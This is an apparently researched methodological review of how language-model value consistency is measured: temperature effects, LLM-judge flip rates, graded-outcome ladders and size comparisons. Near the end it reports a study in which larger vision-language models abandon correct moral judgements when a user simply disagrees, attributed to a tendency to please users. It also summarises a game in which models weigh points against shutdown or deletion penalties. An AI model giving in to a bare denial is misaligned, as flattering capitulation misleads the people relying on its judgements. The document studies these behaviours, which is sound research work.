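| Logit gap | Single replies, T = 1 | Single replies, T = 0.5 | Votes of 11, T = 1 | Single replies, T = 0 |
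|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 52% | 54% | 100% |
| 1 | 61% | 79% | 91% | 100% |
| 3 | 91% | over 99% | over 99% | 100% |

Votes and moderately low temperatures still show a difference between a nearly indifferent model (first row) and a firm one (last row), but greedy decoding removes it.

Temperature also changes how often a model refuses. If "A" has a probability of 0.35, "B" 0.25 and the first word of a refusal 0.40, the model picks an option in 60% of replies at a temperature of 1 but refuses every time under greedy decoding. If the refusal had 0.30 and "A" had 0.45, the model would refuse in 30% of replies at a temperature of 1 but always answer "A" under greedy decoding.

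### Temperature and rewording

The formula for repeats doesn't apply when the prompt changes between draws. If an option has probability p₁ under one wording and p₂ under the other, the two answers agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Under greedy decoding, they always agree if both wordings favour the same option, even slightly, and never agree if the wordings favour different options. For example, if the gap is 1 in one wording and 0.5 in the other, agreement is 56% at a temperature of 1 and 100% at zero. If the second gap is −0.5, so that the model slightly favours the other option, agreement is 44% at a temperature of 1 and 0% at zero.

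The same happens when the options swap places. Suppose a model favours one option by 0.2 and the letter "A" by 0.5. The gap in favour of its preferred option is 0.7 when that option is labelled "A" and −0.3 when it is labelled "B". At a temperature of 1, the model picks that option 67% and 43% of the time, and few people would call this position lock. At a temperature of zero, it answers "A" every time in both orders. A study that uses greedy decoding will therefore find more locked pairs among close choices than one that samples, and its repeated runs will agree perfectly.

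Bonagiri and colleagues put 500 moral questions to a model at several temperatures, either repeating each question five times or asking it in five paraphrases, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Higher temperatures lowered the score for repeats but hardly changed it for paraphrases. They concluded that consistency is an intrinsic property that sampling settings can't fix.

The result supports only the narrower conclusion that rewording already varied the answers so much that sampling added little. It also comes from written answers scored by similarity. With a forced choice, temperature can greatly change how often answers to paraphrases agree, as the example with gaps of 1 and 0.5 shows.

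The same study is an early report of a scaling trend. Across five OPT models, the consistency score rose from 0.24 at 125 million parameters to 0.31 at 13 billion, although GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.68) scored higher than GPT-4 (0.64). Temperature hardly affected the paraphrase scores, so it probably doesn't explain the OPT trend. Fluency is a more likely artefact. The OPT models are base models, and if the smaller ones stray from the question more often, their answers will be less similar whatever moral judgements they contain.

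### A judge that changes its verdict

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two answers to a task. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested how often such a judge's verdict changes when the same comparison is repeated. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, 50 times per pair at a temperature of 1. The flip rate for a pair is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common verdict on that pair.

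| Judge | Flip rate, T = 1 (50 trials) | Flip rate, T = 0 (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini look equally reliable as judges at a temperature of 1, but at a temperature of 0, GPT-4.1-mini flips its judgements almost three times as often as GPT-4o-mini on the same questions. How the two rank on consistency therefore depends on the temperature.

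Part of the fall comes from the smaller number of trials. The less common side of a fair coin comes up in 44% of flips on average when the coin is flipped 50 times, but in only 38% when it is flipped ten times, because small samples are more lopsided. Few of the pairs were that close to evenly split, so this probably accounts for about a percentage point at most.

The flips that remain at temperature zero are harder to explain. Yagubyan suggests that variation in the provider's computations is the likely cause, but didn't test this. Another candidate is the order of the answers, which the main experiment randomised on every trial. If the run at zero did the same, a judge that always favours the first answer would split its verdicts about evenly between the two answers, even if the model had no randomness. On one task, GPT-4.1-mini had a flip rate of 50% at zero. Running each order separately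 would show which explanation is right.

The study also measured how often a majority vote over fewer trials matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time, and it took three trials to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. Three trials were enough for 95% on the 14 easier pairs, which had flip rates below 10%, but even 50 were not enough on the other 15. The smaller votes were drawn from the same data that defined the reference verdict, so they would probably match a fresh set of 50 trials less often.

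A flip rate of 14% means that the judge's verdicts agree with its own majority verdict 86% of the time. The paper compares this figure with the 81% agreement between human raters in an earlier study, but the comparable figure for the judge is how often two of its verdicts agree. With a flip rate of f and two possible verdicts, that probability is 1 − 2f(1 − f). Applying this formula separately to the easy pairs (average flip rate 2.9%) and the hard ones (23.6%) gives about 79% agreement overall, so the judge's apparent advantage over people disappears.

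Voting can't remove the effect of the prompt. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions for ten of the tasks, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 comparisons. With 20 trials per majority verdict, some of these changes may still be noise.

### Agreement on repeats and agreement across stories

*Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Lee, 2026) is the largest study to separate repeating a question from rewording it. Lee collected 366,120 forced-choice answers from eight models at a requested temperature of zero. Each question paired two items, such as security and personal achievement, and specified a professional field, a level of severity and a time frame. The model had to invent a concrete dilemma to fit these conditions and then choose between the items. Each set of conditions appeared in five variants, each with a new story.

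When Lee repeated a subset of the prompts after three to four weeks, the models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. Only 57.4% to 69.2% of the value questions got the same answer in all five story variants. Lee concludes that unstable values come mainly from sensitivity to framing and only slightly from random noise.

The two ranges exaggerate the contrast, because the first compares two answers and the second requires five to match. Counting the pairs of answers that agree puts both on the same scale. If five two-way answers aren't unanimous, they split four to one or three to two. In a four-to-one split, 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree, and in a three-to-two split, 4 of the 10 do. The table gives the resulting limits on how often two variants agree.

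| | Least consistent model | Most consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| All five variants agree | 57.4% | 69.2% |
| Two variants agree | 74% to 83% | 82% to 88% |

There is still a gap from the 92% to 99% for repeats, but it is closer to 10 or 15 points than to 30. Lee also reports that at least three of the five variants agreed in every case, and takes this as confirmation of genuine preferences. But with two options and five answers, at least three must always agree, so random answers would also give 100%.

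The experiment can't show that noise is unimportant in ordinary use, because a temperature of zero removes most of it. At a temperature of 1, repeated runs would agree less often, and noise would account for more of the disagreement between variants. Framing also doesn't explain all of the remaining disagreement. The variants are different dilemmas that the model wrote, and someone who generally ranks security above achievement might reasonably choose achievement in a story where little is at risk.

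### Do uncertain answers predict fragile ones?

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested whether answers that vary between repeats are also the ones that change with the wording. If they are, researchers could find fragile judgements without writing paraphrases. The study used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models assigned blame by choosing among five verdicts at a temperature of 0.4. For 200 of the conflicts, the researchers collected 15 repeats and computed the entropy of the verdicts.

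Entropy over repeats predicted which verdicts would change after an edit to the text. To avoid using the same reply twice, the researchers computed the entropy from 14 of the repeats and counted changes from the verdict in the remaining one. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71.

Some of the correlation between uncertainty and flipped verdicts would appear even if editing the text had no effect. A model that gives one verdict with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4 will contradict its first answer 48% of the time when given the same text again. Uncertain cases therefore flip more often in any comparison of single replies. Separating the repeats doesn't solve this, because the reference reply is still a random draw. To show that uncertain judgements are also more sensitive to wording, researchers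 would have to subtract the flips that repetition alone produces.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva estimate this background rate, which they call the noise floor. On average, a model's three runs were not unanimous on 8.3% of conflicts, with rates ranging from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek. Surface edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, while retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%. They conclude that the surface edits had no effect beyond noise.

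That conclusion is too strong, because the two rates measure different things. The noise floor measures how often three replies disagree at all, while the flip rate measures how often one new reply differs from the most common of three. With two possible verdicts, noise alone produces a flip rate between one third and two thirds of the noise floor. A noise floor of 8.3% corresponds to a flip rate of about 3% to 6%, and the flip rate for surface edits is slightly higher. For GPT-4.1, it exceeded the noise floor even without this correction (7.3% against 3.9%). The effect of point of view is much larger than the noise by either measure.

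The noise floor also depends on the temperature. When two options differ by 1 logit, two samples from the same prompt agree 86% of the time at a temperature of 0.4, but 61% of the time at 1. At a higher temperature, noise would have hidden more of the effect of rewording, and at zero almost every flip would have counted as an effect of the edit.

### When temperature zero is not what ran

A researcher who requests a temperature of zero may not get it. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 96 categories, such as trees or cheeses. Parikh sent the requests through OpenRouter, which passes them on to the companies that host the models. After collecting answers at a temperature of 1, Parikh repeated the whole set at zero. The answers became no less varied for 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

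The number 47 may be somewhat too high. A model passed only if its ratio of distinct answers to runs fell by at least 0.05 over four runs. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only 1.2 distinct answers in eight runs at a temperature of 1, so it could hardly have passed, because its answers had almost no variety to lose. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 averaged about 1.8, which left more room for a fall, so their failures are better evidence that the setting had no effect.

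This casts some doubt on other studies that report a temperature of zero. Lee also used OpenRouter, and Lee's eight models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Parikh's tests came months later and didn't cover GPT-5 Nano, so the setting may have worked when Lee ran the experiment. If it didn't, some of the disagreement between story variants in those two models was sampling noise.

Even a provider that applies temperature zero may not return identical answers. Computers round the results of their additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the provider processes in the same batch. The resulting tiny changes in the logits can reverse a choice between "A" and "B" only if the two are almost tied. Variation at temperature zero should therefore be most common on questions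 where the options' logits are closest. In a long answer, one changed word can also alter everything that follows.

An outside researcher can detect either problem only by repeating prompts. The prompts have to include some that the model answers differently across repeats at a temperature of 1, because a researcher can't tell whether the temperature setting works from a prompt that always gets the same answer.

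### The temperature check in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their sampling temperature of 1 affected their results. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the mean utilities they fitted at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. The number of replies per prompt mattered more than the temperature.

This is good evidence that the two models' rankings don't depend on temperature, but it says nothing about their coherence scores. Suppose a model's logit gap between any two outcomes equals the difference in their utilities, and three outcomes have utilities of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, every gap counts double, so a researcher who fits utilities to the replies gets 4, 2 and 0. The two sets have a correlation of exactly 1. The scores based on the same replies change considerably:

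| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 78% | 91% | 100% |
| Cycle rate, single replies | 13% | 3% | 0% |

Taking the majority of 20 replies would reduce the cycles at a temperature of 1, but the scores would still depend on temperature. A suitable check would be to recompute confidence, cycle rate and held-out accuracy at each temperature, including for small models, whose weaker preferences leave these scores more room to change.

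The temperature check in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), which used models to imitate survey respondents, has the same limitation because it compared averages. Average scores moved by at most about 0.02 points on a four-point scale across three temperatures.

The survey by Mazeika and colleagues used one temperature for all models, so unequal settings are unlikely to have caused its scaling trend. The size of the trend still depends on the temperature. If each pair were presented in both orders with greedy decoding, a model's confidence would be 50% when it gave the same letter both times and 100% otherwise. Average confidence would then measure only how often the model gives the same letter in both orders.

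### How greedy decoding can mislead comparisons of model size

When the same prompt is repeated, greedy decoding can only hide a difference between models, since it moves all of them towards 100% consistency. When the wording varies, it can also reverse the difference. In an invented example, a small model has a weak but stable preference, with a logit gap of 0.2 in every wording of every question. A large model has a strong preference, with a gap of 4, but in one wording out of ten the gap is equally large in the opposite direction.

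| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, T = 1 | 50% | 96% |
| Repeats, T = 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Across wordings, T = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Across wordings, T = 0 | 100% | 82% |

The large model's consistency score across wordings is 30 points higher than the small model's at a temperature of 1 and 18 points lower at zero. Both results describe the replies correctly. The result at 1 is more relevant to someone who will use the model at that temperature and see one reply, while the result at zero is more relevant to whether a model's favourite option depends on how a researcher phrases the choice. Neither result shows that one model is more consistent in general.

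Real models also differ in how strongly they respond to temperature. Parikh scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with the other models'. Of the 105 models, WizardLM-2 had the fifth most unusual answers at a temperature of 1 and the least unusual at zero. Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed, though the temperature setting may not have taken effect. These scores measure originality, but the same cause affects consistency. A model that spreads its probability widely changes most under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. If the small models in a sample spread their probability more widely than the large ones, greedy decoding will raise their repeat agreement most and flatten any trend with size.

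Ignored temperature settings can make equally consistent models appear to differ. Suppose a researcher runs a small open model locally and a large proprietary one through a company's service, requesting a temperature of zero for both, and the service ignores the request. If both models have a logit gap of 1, the small one will repeat itself 100% of the time and the large one 61%. The models that ignored the setting in Parikh's test include many of the most capable ones, so this error would tend to hide an increase in consistency with capability rather than produce one.

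## Comparisons of model sizes with different instruments

Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence mainly through A-or-B choices between outcomes from a fixed list. If coherence really rises with model size, studies that use other instruments should find the same rise. Several such studies appeared in 2025 and 2026, and most of those that allow a comparison of model sizes found no steady increase. These instruments also have artefacts, so their results need to be checked just as carefully.

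### Ladders of graded outcomes

*Incoherent Values?* contains the most direct test. It takes outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and adds three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-tier "ladder" with the original in the middle. In one ladder, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. Tier 1 is a faint flicker of contentment, and tier 7 is the most intense happiness the person has ever felt. A model that prefers ten minutes of ordinary happiness to some other outcome should also prefer ten minutes of intense happiness to it.

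Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new tiers, people checked them, and GPT-5.5 audited 146 ladders. To stay in, a ladder had to pass three tests:

- GPT-5.5 preferred the higher tier in at least 95% of direct comparisons.
- It put all seven tiers in the intended order.
- It found no strong evidence that the steps changed something other than the graded property.

One hundred ladders passed all three tests. The last test was lenient. Only nine of the 146 ladders had six clearly clean steps, but the researchers also kept 115 with inconclusive results.

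They then compared every tier with 30 fixed statements, using 20 forced-choice trials per pair, ten in each option order, at a temperature of zero. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per tier, where the win rate is the share of trials in which the model picks the ladder's outcome. There are 3,000 curves for each of 16 configurations (a model with reasoning either on or off). Strict monotonicity is the share of curves that never fall from one tier to the next. The second measure is the share of curves with a statistically significant rise under the Jonckheere–Terpstra test. Each cell below lists strict monotonicity, then the share with a significant rise.

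| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% / 86.1% | 58.2% / 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% / 82.3% | 74.3% / 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% / 77.2% | 58.6% / 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% / 63.5% | 80.1% / 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% / 79.1% | 70.7% / 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 71.9% / 89.6% | 74.0% / 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% / 81.5% | – |
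| Ministral 3B | 58.2% / 83.6% | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% / 84.0% |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% / 87.4% | – |

In the GPT-5.4 family, strict monotonicity rises from Nano to Mini and then falls for Standard, the largest of the three, whether reasoning is on or off. Llama 3.1 8B scores higher than GPT-5.4 Standard in either mode. The researchers conclude that their results don't support the claim that coherence emerges with scale.

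The researchers caution that developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on the outputs of a larger model, so a small model's coherence may come partly from the larger one. They also conjecture that distillation itself makes models more coherent. The experiment doesn't test this, because it includes no pair of models that differ only in whether they were distilled.

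The evidence against a size trend also comes mostly from one family, whose parameter counts OpenAI doesn't publish. Three of the open models have their sizes in their names, and with reasoning off their scores rise with size, from 58.2% at 3 billion parameters to 60.0% at 8 billion and 71.9% at 120 billion. Neither these three models, which come from three developers, nor the three from OpenAI are enough to establish whether scores depend on size.

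### What strict monotonicity rewards

A curve passes if it never falls, so a flat curve passes. A model that picks the fixed statement in all 20 trials at every tier gets full marks for that curve, and so does a model with position lock, which scores exactly one half at every tier.

Opus 4.6 has the highest strict monotonicity in the study and also the flattest curves. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves passed but only 58.0% rose significantly, so at least 22.1% of all its curves, or more than a quarter of those that passed, did so without a significant rise. At most 58.0% of Opus's curves could have both passed and risen significantly, compared with at most 60.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, so Opus might not be ahead of a much smaller model on that stricter count.

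If the fixed statement is far better than anything on the ladder, every tier should have a win rate of zero, so flat curves aren't a fault in Opus. When Opus compared two tiers of a ladder directly, it picked the higher one at least 98% of the time, so it can distinguish the tiers. But a flat curve gives no evidence that the model applied the grading in that comparison, and models that judge the differences between outcomes to be larger will produce more flat curves.

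In all six models that the researchers tested with and without reasoning, the share of curves with a significant rise fell when reasoning was on, while strict monotonicity rose in five of the six. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore come from curves that became flat rather than better ordered.

#### Noise and small dips

Random variation lowers the score by reversing the order of neighbouring tiers in some curves. This happens less often for decisive models, even if their rankings are no better. Suppose a model picks each of two neighbouring tiers over the fixed statement half the time. With 20 independent trials per tier, the two counts are equal with probability 0.125, so the higher tier gets the lower count with probability (1 − 0.125)/2, or about 44%. If the true win rate is 90% at both tiers, the chance of a reversal is 39%, and at 99% it is 15%.

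A curve across seven tiers has six steps, and it fails if any of them reverses. A model whose true win rate rises in equal steps from 20% to 80% has perfectly ordered preferences, but with 20 trials per tier, each step has roughly a one in five chance of reversing. Fewer than 30% of that model's curves would pass. A model that answered at random would pass about 0.2% of the time.

The temperature of zero should remove most of this noise, because it makes the ten trials in each order near copies of one another, but it can also exaggerate small changes in preference. If a model's probability of picking the ladder's outcome moves from 51% at one tier to 49% at the next, greedy decoding can turn the change into a drop from 100% to 0%. The researchers observe that models commit decisively in single trials, with win rates near 0 or 1, but greedy decoding would also produce such win rates from weak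 preferences. The near copies also make the trend test's result look more certain than it should, because the test treats all 20 trials as independent.

The temperature setting may not have taken effect in every model. Parikh found that requesting a temperature of zero did not make answers from GPT-5 and later GPT models any less varied, but those requests went through OpenRouter, whereas the ladder study sent its GPT-5.4 requests to OpenAI. If GPT-5.4 sampled its answers while Llama 3.1 8B used greedy decoding, noise would have lowered only GPT-5.4's score, and Llama's lead would be partly an artefact. The study sent requests to all three GPT-5.4 models by the same route, so sampling noise can explain the order of Mini and Standard only if Standard is less decisive than Mini.

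A curve can also fail without containing a preference cycle. The researchers argue that a model contradicts itself if it prefers A to B, prefers an improved A to A, and yet prefers B to the improved A. A win rate that falls from 100% to 95% fails the curve, but the model still prefers both tiers to the fixed statement. The majority choice reverses only if the win rate falls below 50%. A fairer score would count significant falls and report flat curves separately. The researchers define such a count, based on neighbouring tiers whose confidence intervals don't overlap, but they leave it out of their results tables.

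The differences between topics don't rule out noise as the main cause of the failures. Scores without reasoning ranged from 38% on personal freedom to 68% on life and species, and the paper argues that noise would have affected all topics equally. However, noise mainly reverses close comparisons, and some topics may contain more of these than others. The two scores are also uncertain, because personal freedom has only three ladders and life and species has only four.

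Some dips in win rate may come from the wording of the tiers. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show GLM-4.5 Hybrid comparing the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death. The win rate falls from tier 3 to tier 4 and again from tier 6 to tier 7. Tier 4 is the short original sentence, while Opus 4.6 wrote longer and more vivid sentences for the other six tiers. If falls at tier 4 are unusually common across the ladders, the change of style is a likely cause.

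#### The base model's 10.1%

GLM-4.5 base has by far the lowest strict monotonicity, yet its curves are almost monotone. For each set of win rates, the researchers fitted the closest curve that never changes direction. The base model's fit has an R² of 0.964, the second highest of the 16 configurations.

The contradiction could be explained by a difference in measurement, since the researchers counted written answers for every other model but scored the base model by its log-probabilities. Suppose a model picks the ladder's outcome with probability 0.90, 0.93, 0.92, 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98 at the seven tiers, in both option orders. Read as probabilities, this curve fails because of the drop from 0.93 to 0.92. Under greedy decoding, the model picks the ladder's outcome 20 times out of 20 at every tier, so the same preferences give a flat curve that passes. Counts under greedy decoding tie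 like this very often, which almost never happens with probabilities.

This explanation is plausible but not certain. The trend test requires counts of trials, and the researchers don't explain how they got counts from log-probabilities. If they rounded the probabilities to twentieths, ties would be fairly common. If they drew 20 samples, the base model would have had full sampling noise, unlike the other models, which used greedy decoding. In their appendix, they suggest instead that the base model has a strong trend in the wrong direction. That can't be true of most of its curves, because the test detects only upward trends and found them in 87.4% of the curves.

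The slides present the gap between GLM-4.5 base (10.1%) and GLM-4.5 Hybrid (79.5%) as strong support for the view that a base model is a mixture of many personas from which later training selects. The comparison can't provide strong support while the two models have different readouts. Scoring the hybrid by log-probability as well would show how much of the gap remains.

### A test that flat choices fail

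The same behaviour can pass or fail depending on the criterion. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which picking 1, 2 or 3 earns that many points. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or a cut in computing capacity, with an intensity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, picking 2 earns the model free time. The researchers collected 50 replies at each of the 11 intensities for each of the 48 combinations of model and version.

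A model that weighs the penalty against the points should pick 3 less often as the penalty grows. In 23 combinations, the model's choices had a statistically significant relationship with intensity, and in 15 the model switched between options somewhere within the range. Only five met the researchers' criterion for coherence, which requires either a graded response or a clear threshold. Five combinations match the 10.4% given in the abstract, but the introduction gives 8.3%, which would be four. In 26 combinations, the researchers detected no trade-off.

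The prompt tells the model that its goal is to maximise points. A model that picks 3 every time follows the instruction and has a perfectly stable preference, but it doesn't count as coherent because it shows no trade-off. Under strict monotonicity, the same flat curve would get full marks. A model therefore visibly traded points against the penalty or reward in 5 of the 48 combinations, and some of the other 43 may be coherent in the ordinary sense. The models come from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, whose developers don't publish sizes, so the study is of little use for comparing model sizes.

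### The variance share of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a different question about scale. When a model gets something wrong, does it make the same mistake each time or a different one? They usually collected at least 30 answers per question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, with both summed over a set of questions. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors average out to zero scores 1.

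In this report's terms, the measure concerns consistency across repeats, not coherence across different choices. It is the ratio of variance to total error (squared bias plus variance), so it can rise even as a model becomes more consistent. For example, if squared bias is 0.30 and variance is 0.10, the variance share is 25%. If a larger model reduces both to 0.05, the share rises to 50%, even though variance has halved and total error has fallen by three quarters.

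The link with accuracy is especially close for a question with two options. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability q. With squared error, which is one of the versions the researchers tried, squared bias is (1 − q)², variance is q(1 − q), and the total is 1 − q, so

variance share = q(1 − q)/(1 − q) = q.

On a single question of this kind, the variance share equals the accuracy, so a model that improves from 60% to 90% correct must also rise from 60% to 90% on error-incoherence.

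The result over a set of questions depends on which errors remain. In the invented example below, the small model answers each question in the hard set correctly 10% of the time, and the large model 50%. The easy set has nine questions that the small model gets right 80% of the time and the large model 99%, plus one that both always get wrong, perhaps because the answer key has a mistake.

| Variance share of error | Small model | Large model |
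|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 10% | 50% |
| Easy questions | 51% | 8% |

The large model is more accurate on both sets. Inconsistency accounts for a larger share of its error on the hard questions, because it is right half the time where the small model is reliably wrong. The share is smaller on the easy questions, because almost all the large model's remaining error comes from the question it always gets wrong.

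Hägele and colleagues found much the same pattern on MMLU with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They sorted the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty. As models grew, the variance share fell on the easiest questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though they describe the rise as noisy. Their questions have more than two options and their main measure isn't squared error, so the formula above doesn't apply exactly. Still, rising accuracy alone could produce a similar pattern.

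They also trained small models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a larger share of the error. The comparison is controlled, but the task is very different from making a value judgement.

#### The dispute over the size result

The abstract states that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM objects that the variance share stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments. For the Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. He adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, while a nearly perfect model with tiny variance and even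 smaller bias would count as almost entirely incoherent.

Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that the ratio describes the make-up of a model's errors, not how many it makes. He pointed out that two of the three settings in the study's main figure on size show a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. These are the imitation task and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by how intelligent and how coherent they seemed. The third setting, the only one that tests language models on questions, gave mixed results, so RobertM's argument is stronger on this point.

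In a comment under RobertM's post, a member of the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent in their revised blog post. Another reply, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the ratio also combines failures with different causes and remedies.

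#### Reasoning length and pooling

Hägele and colleagues regard their result on reasoning length as the most robust. In Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, the variance share grew as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Because harder questions call for longer reasoning, the researchers also split the answers to each question at its median reasoning length. The longer half had a clearly higher variance share at similar accuracy.

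Splitting each question's attempts by length controls for the difficulty of the question but not for the answer the model reaches. If one option has a short justification and several others need long ones, the long attempts will contain a wider variety of answers, even if length has no effect on the model's reliability.

Raising the reasoning budget had a different effect from reasoning that happened to run long. Larger budgets slightly lowered the variance share in every model except Sonnet 4. A study that raises the budget for all models and one that compares long and short attempts can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether reasoning makes answers more consistent.

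Pooling answers also lowers the share of error due to variance. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. With squared bias and variance both at 0.05, averaging five answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and its share from 50% to 17%. As with majority votes and cycle rates, two studies of the same model can report very different shares because they pool differently.

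### Size comparisons with other tests

One recent study, *AI Revealed Preferences*, does support the original claim. In it, 20 models chose between two tasks or questions and then had to carry out their choice. Preference cycles became rarer and preferences stronger as capability rose. The study measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score that ranged from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT-5.4. The researchers present the result as confirmation of Mazeika and colleagues' findings with new materials.

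An advantage of the study is that all models ran at a requested temperature of 1 through the same service. The researchers also fitted a separate term for position bias, so a pull towards one letter doesn't count as a weak preference. They chose the index over MMLU because many of these models score too close to the top of MMLU for it to separate them. But as in Mazeika and colleagues' survey, the rarer cycles and the stronger preferences aren't independent evidence of coherence. The study also measures capability, not size, so its results can't be compared directly with the order of the three GPT-5.4 models.

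Comparisons within one model family hold the developer fixed, and usually the generation. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters after assigning them moral values. The assigned values shifted answers in similar directions at every size. The larger models chose more extreme options and changed their stance more when the assigned values changed, while the 7-billion-parameter model stayed closer to its default answers. The larger models would therefore rank higher on an evaluation that rewards firm answers and lower on one that rewards stable answers across settings.

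*Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tested whether models that take images as well as text kept their moral judgements under pressure. When the user denied that a judgement was right, larger models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma families often gave in more than smaller ones, which the researchers attribute to a greater tendency to please the user. Size made little difference when the pressure came from persuasive arguments, text inserted into the image or visual hints. A bare denial gives a model no reason to change its judgement, so giving in to one is a clearer inconsistency than responding to newly assigned values. Training for agreeableness could also strengthen this tendency in a model of any size.

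*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored how sophisticated the moral explanations of models from different families were on six dilemmas. Consistency across the dilemmas had a correlation of −0.46 with parameter count, which wasn't significant. This is limited evidence about the effect of size, because every model's consistency was above 0.90 on a scale with a maximum of 1, which left little room for differences. The measure also concerns the style of explanation, so a model could score as consistent while contradicting itself about what to do.

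*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Larger models came closer to average human choices in self-driving car dilemmas, with the distance falling by about a fifth for each tenfold increase in size. Large models also differed less from one another, which the researchers interpret as more consistent moral judgement. However, agreement between models differs from agreement among one model's answers. A model that often contradicts itself could still match the human averages, and a model with firm but unusual values would be far from those averages.

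### What changes along with size

None of these studies isolates size, because other features of the models or the procedure change with it. Reasoning mode is the easiest of these to see. Turning it on raised GPT-5.4 Nano's strict monotonicity by 32.9 percentage points, more than the gap between any two sizes of GPT-5.4 in the same mode. A study comparing Nano with reasoning to Standard without it would find Nano 17 points ahead, while one comparing Nano without reasoning to Standard with it would find Standard 33 points ahead. But reasoning lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score by 8.8 points.

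The reasoning runs also had different output limits, with 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models and 3,000 for the others. If the limit covers GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning, it would have cut off longer deliberations before they reached an answer. The researchers drop unparseable replies, so GPT-5.4's scores would then come mainly from comparisons that it settled quickly. The number of dropped replies would be enough to check this, but the results tables don't give it.

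The researchers also accessed the models by different routes. They used OpenAI's batch service for the GPT-5.4 models and OpenRouter for most others, and ran the GLM base model themselves. Won and colleagues found that changing only the client reduced position lock in Claude Opus 4.8, so differences between models accessed by different routes may partly be due to the routes. Running open models of several sizes on one's own hardware, with the same prompt and settings, would remove this confound.

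Post-training and distillation are harder to control because they happen before the researcher gets the model. Developers may give each size a different mix of instruction data and preference training, and Sauter and Schirmer's results for three versions of Mistral 7B suggest that such training can change decisiveness with no change in size. Distillation could have a similar effect. A student trained on its teacher's sampled answers rather than the teacher's full probabilities may learn to give the teacher's usual choice more consistently than the teacher does. Noise would then make fewer of the student's curves non-monotonic, so it could score above its teacher on strict monotonicity even if its values were no better ordered.

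Comparing sizes within one family doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of training unless the developer documents how it trained each model. A cleaner test would be to train models of several sizes from scratch on the same data, give them all the same post-training, and add a distilled version at each of the smaller sizes. The difference between the distilled and ordinary versions would measure the effect of distillation, and the trend among the ordinary versions would measure the effect of size.
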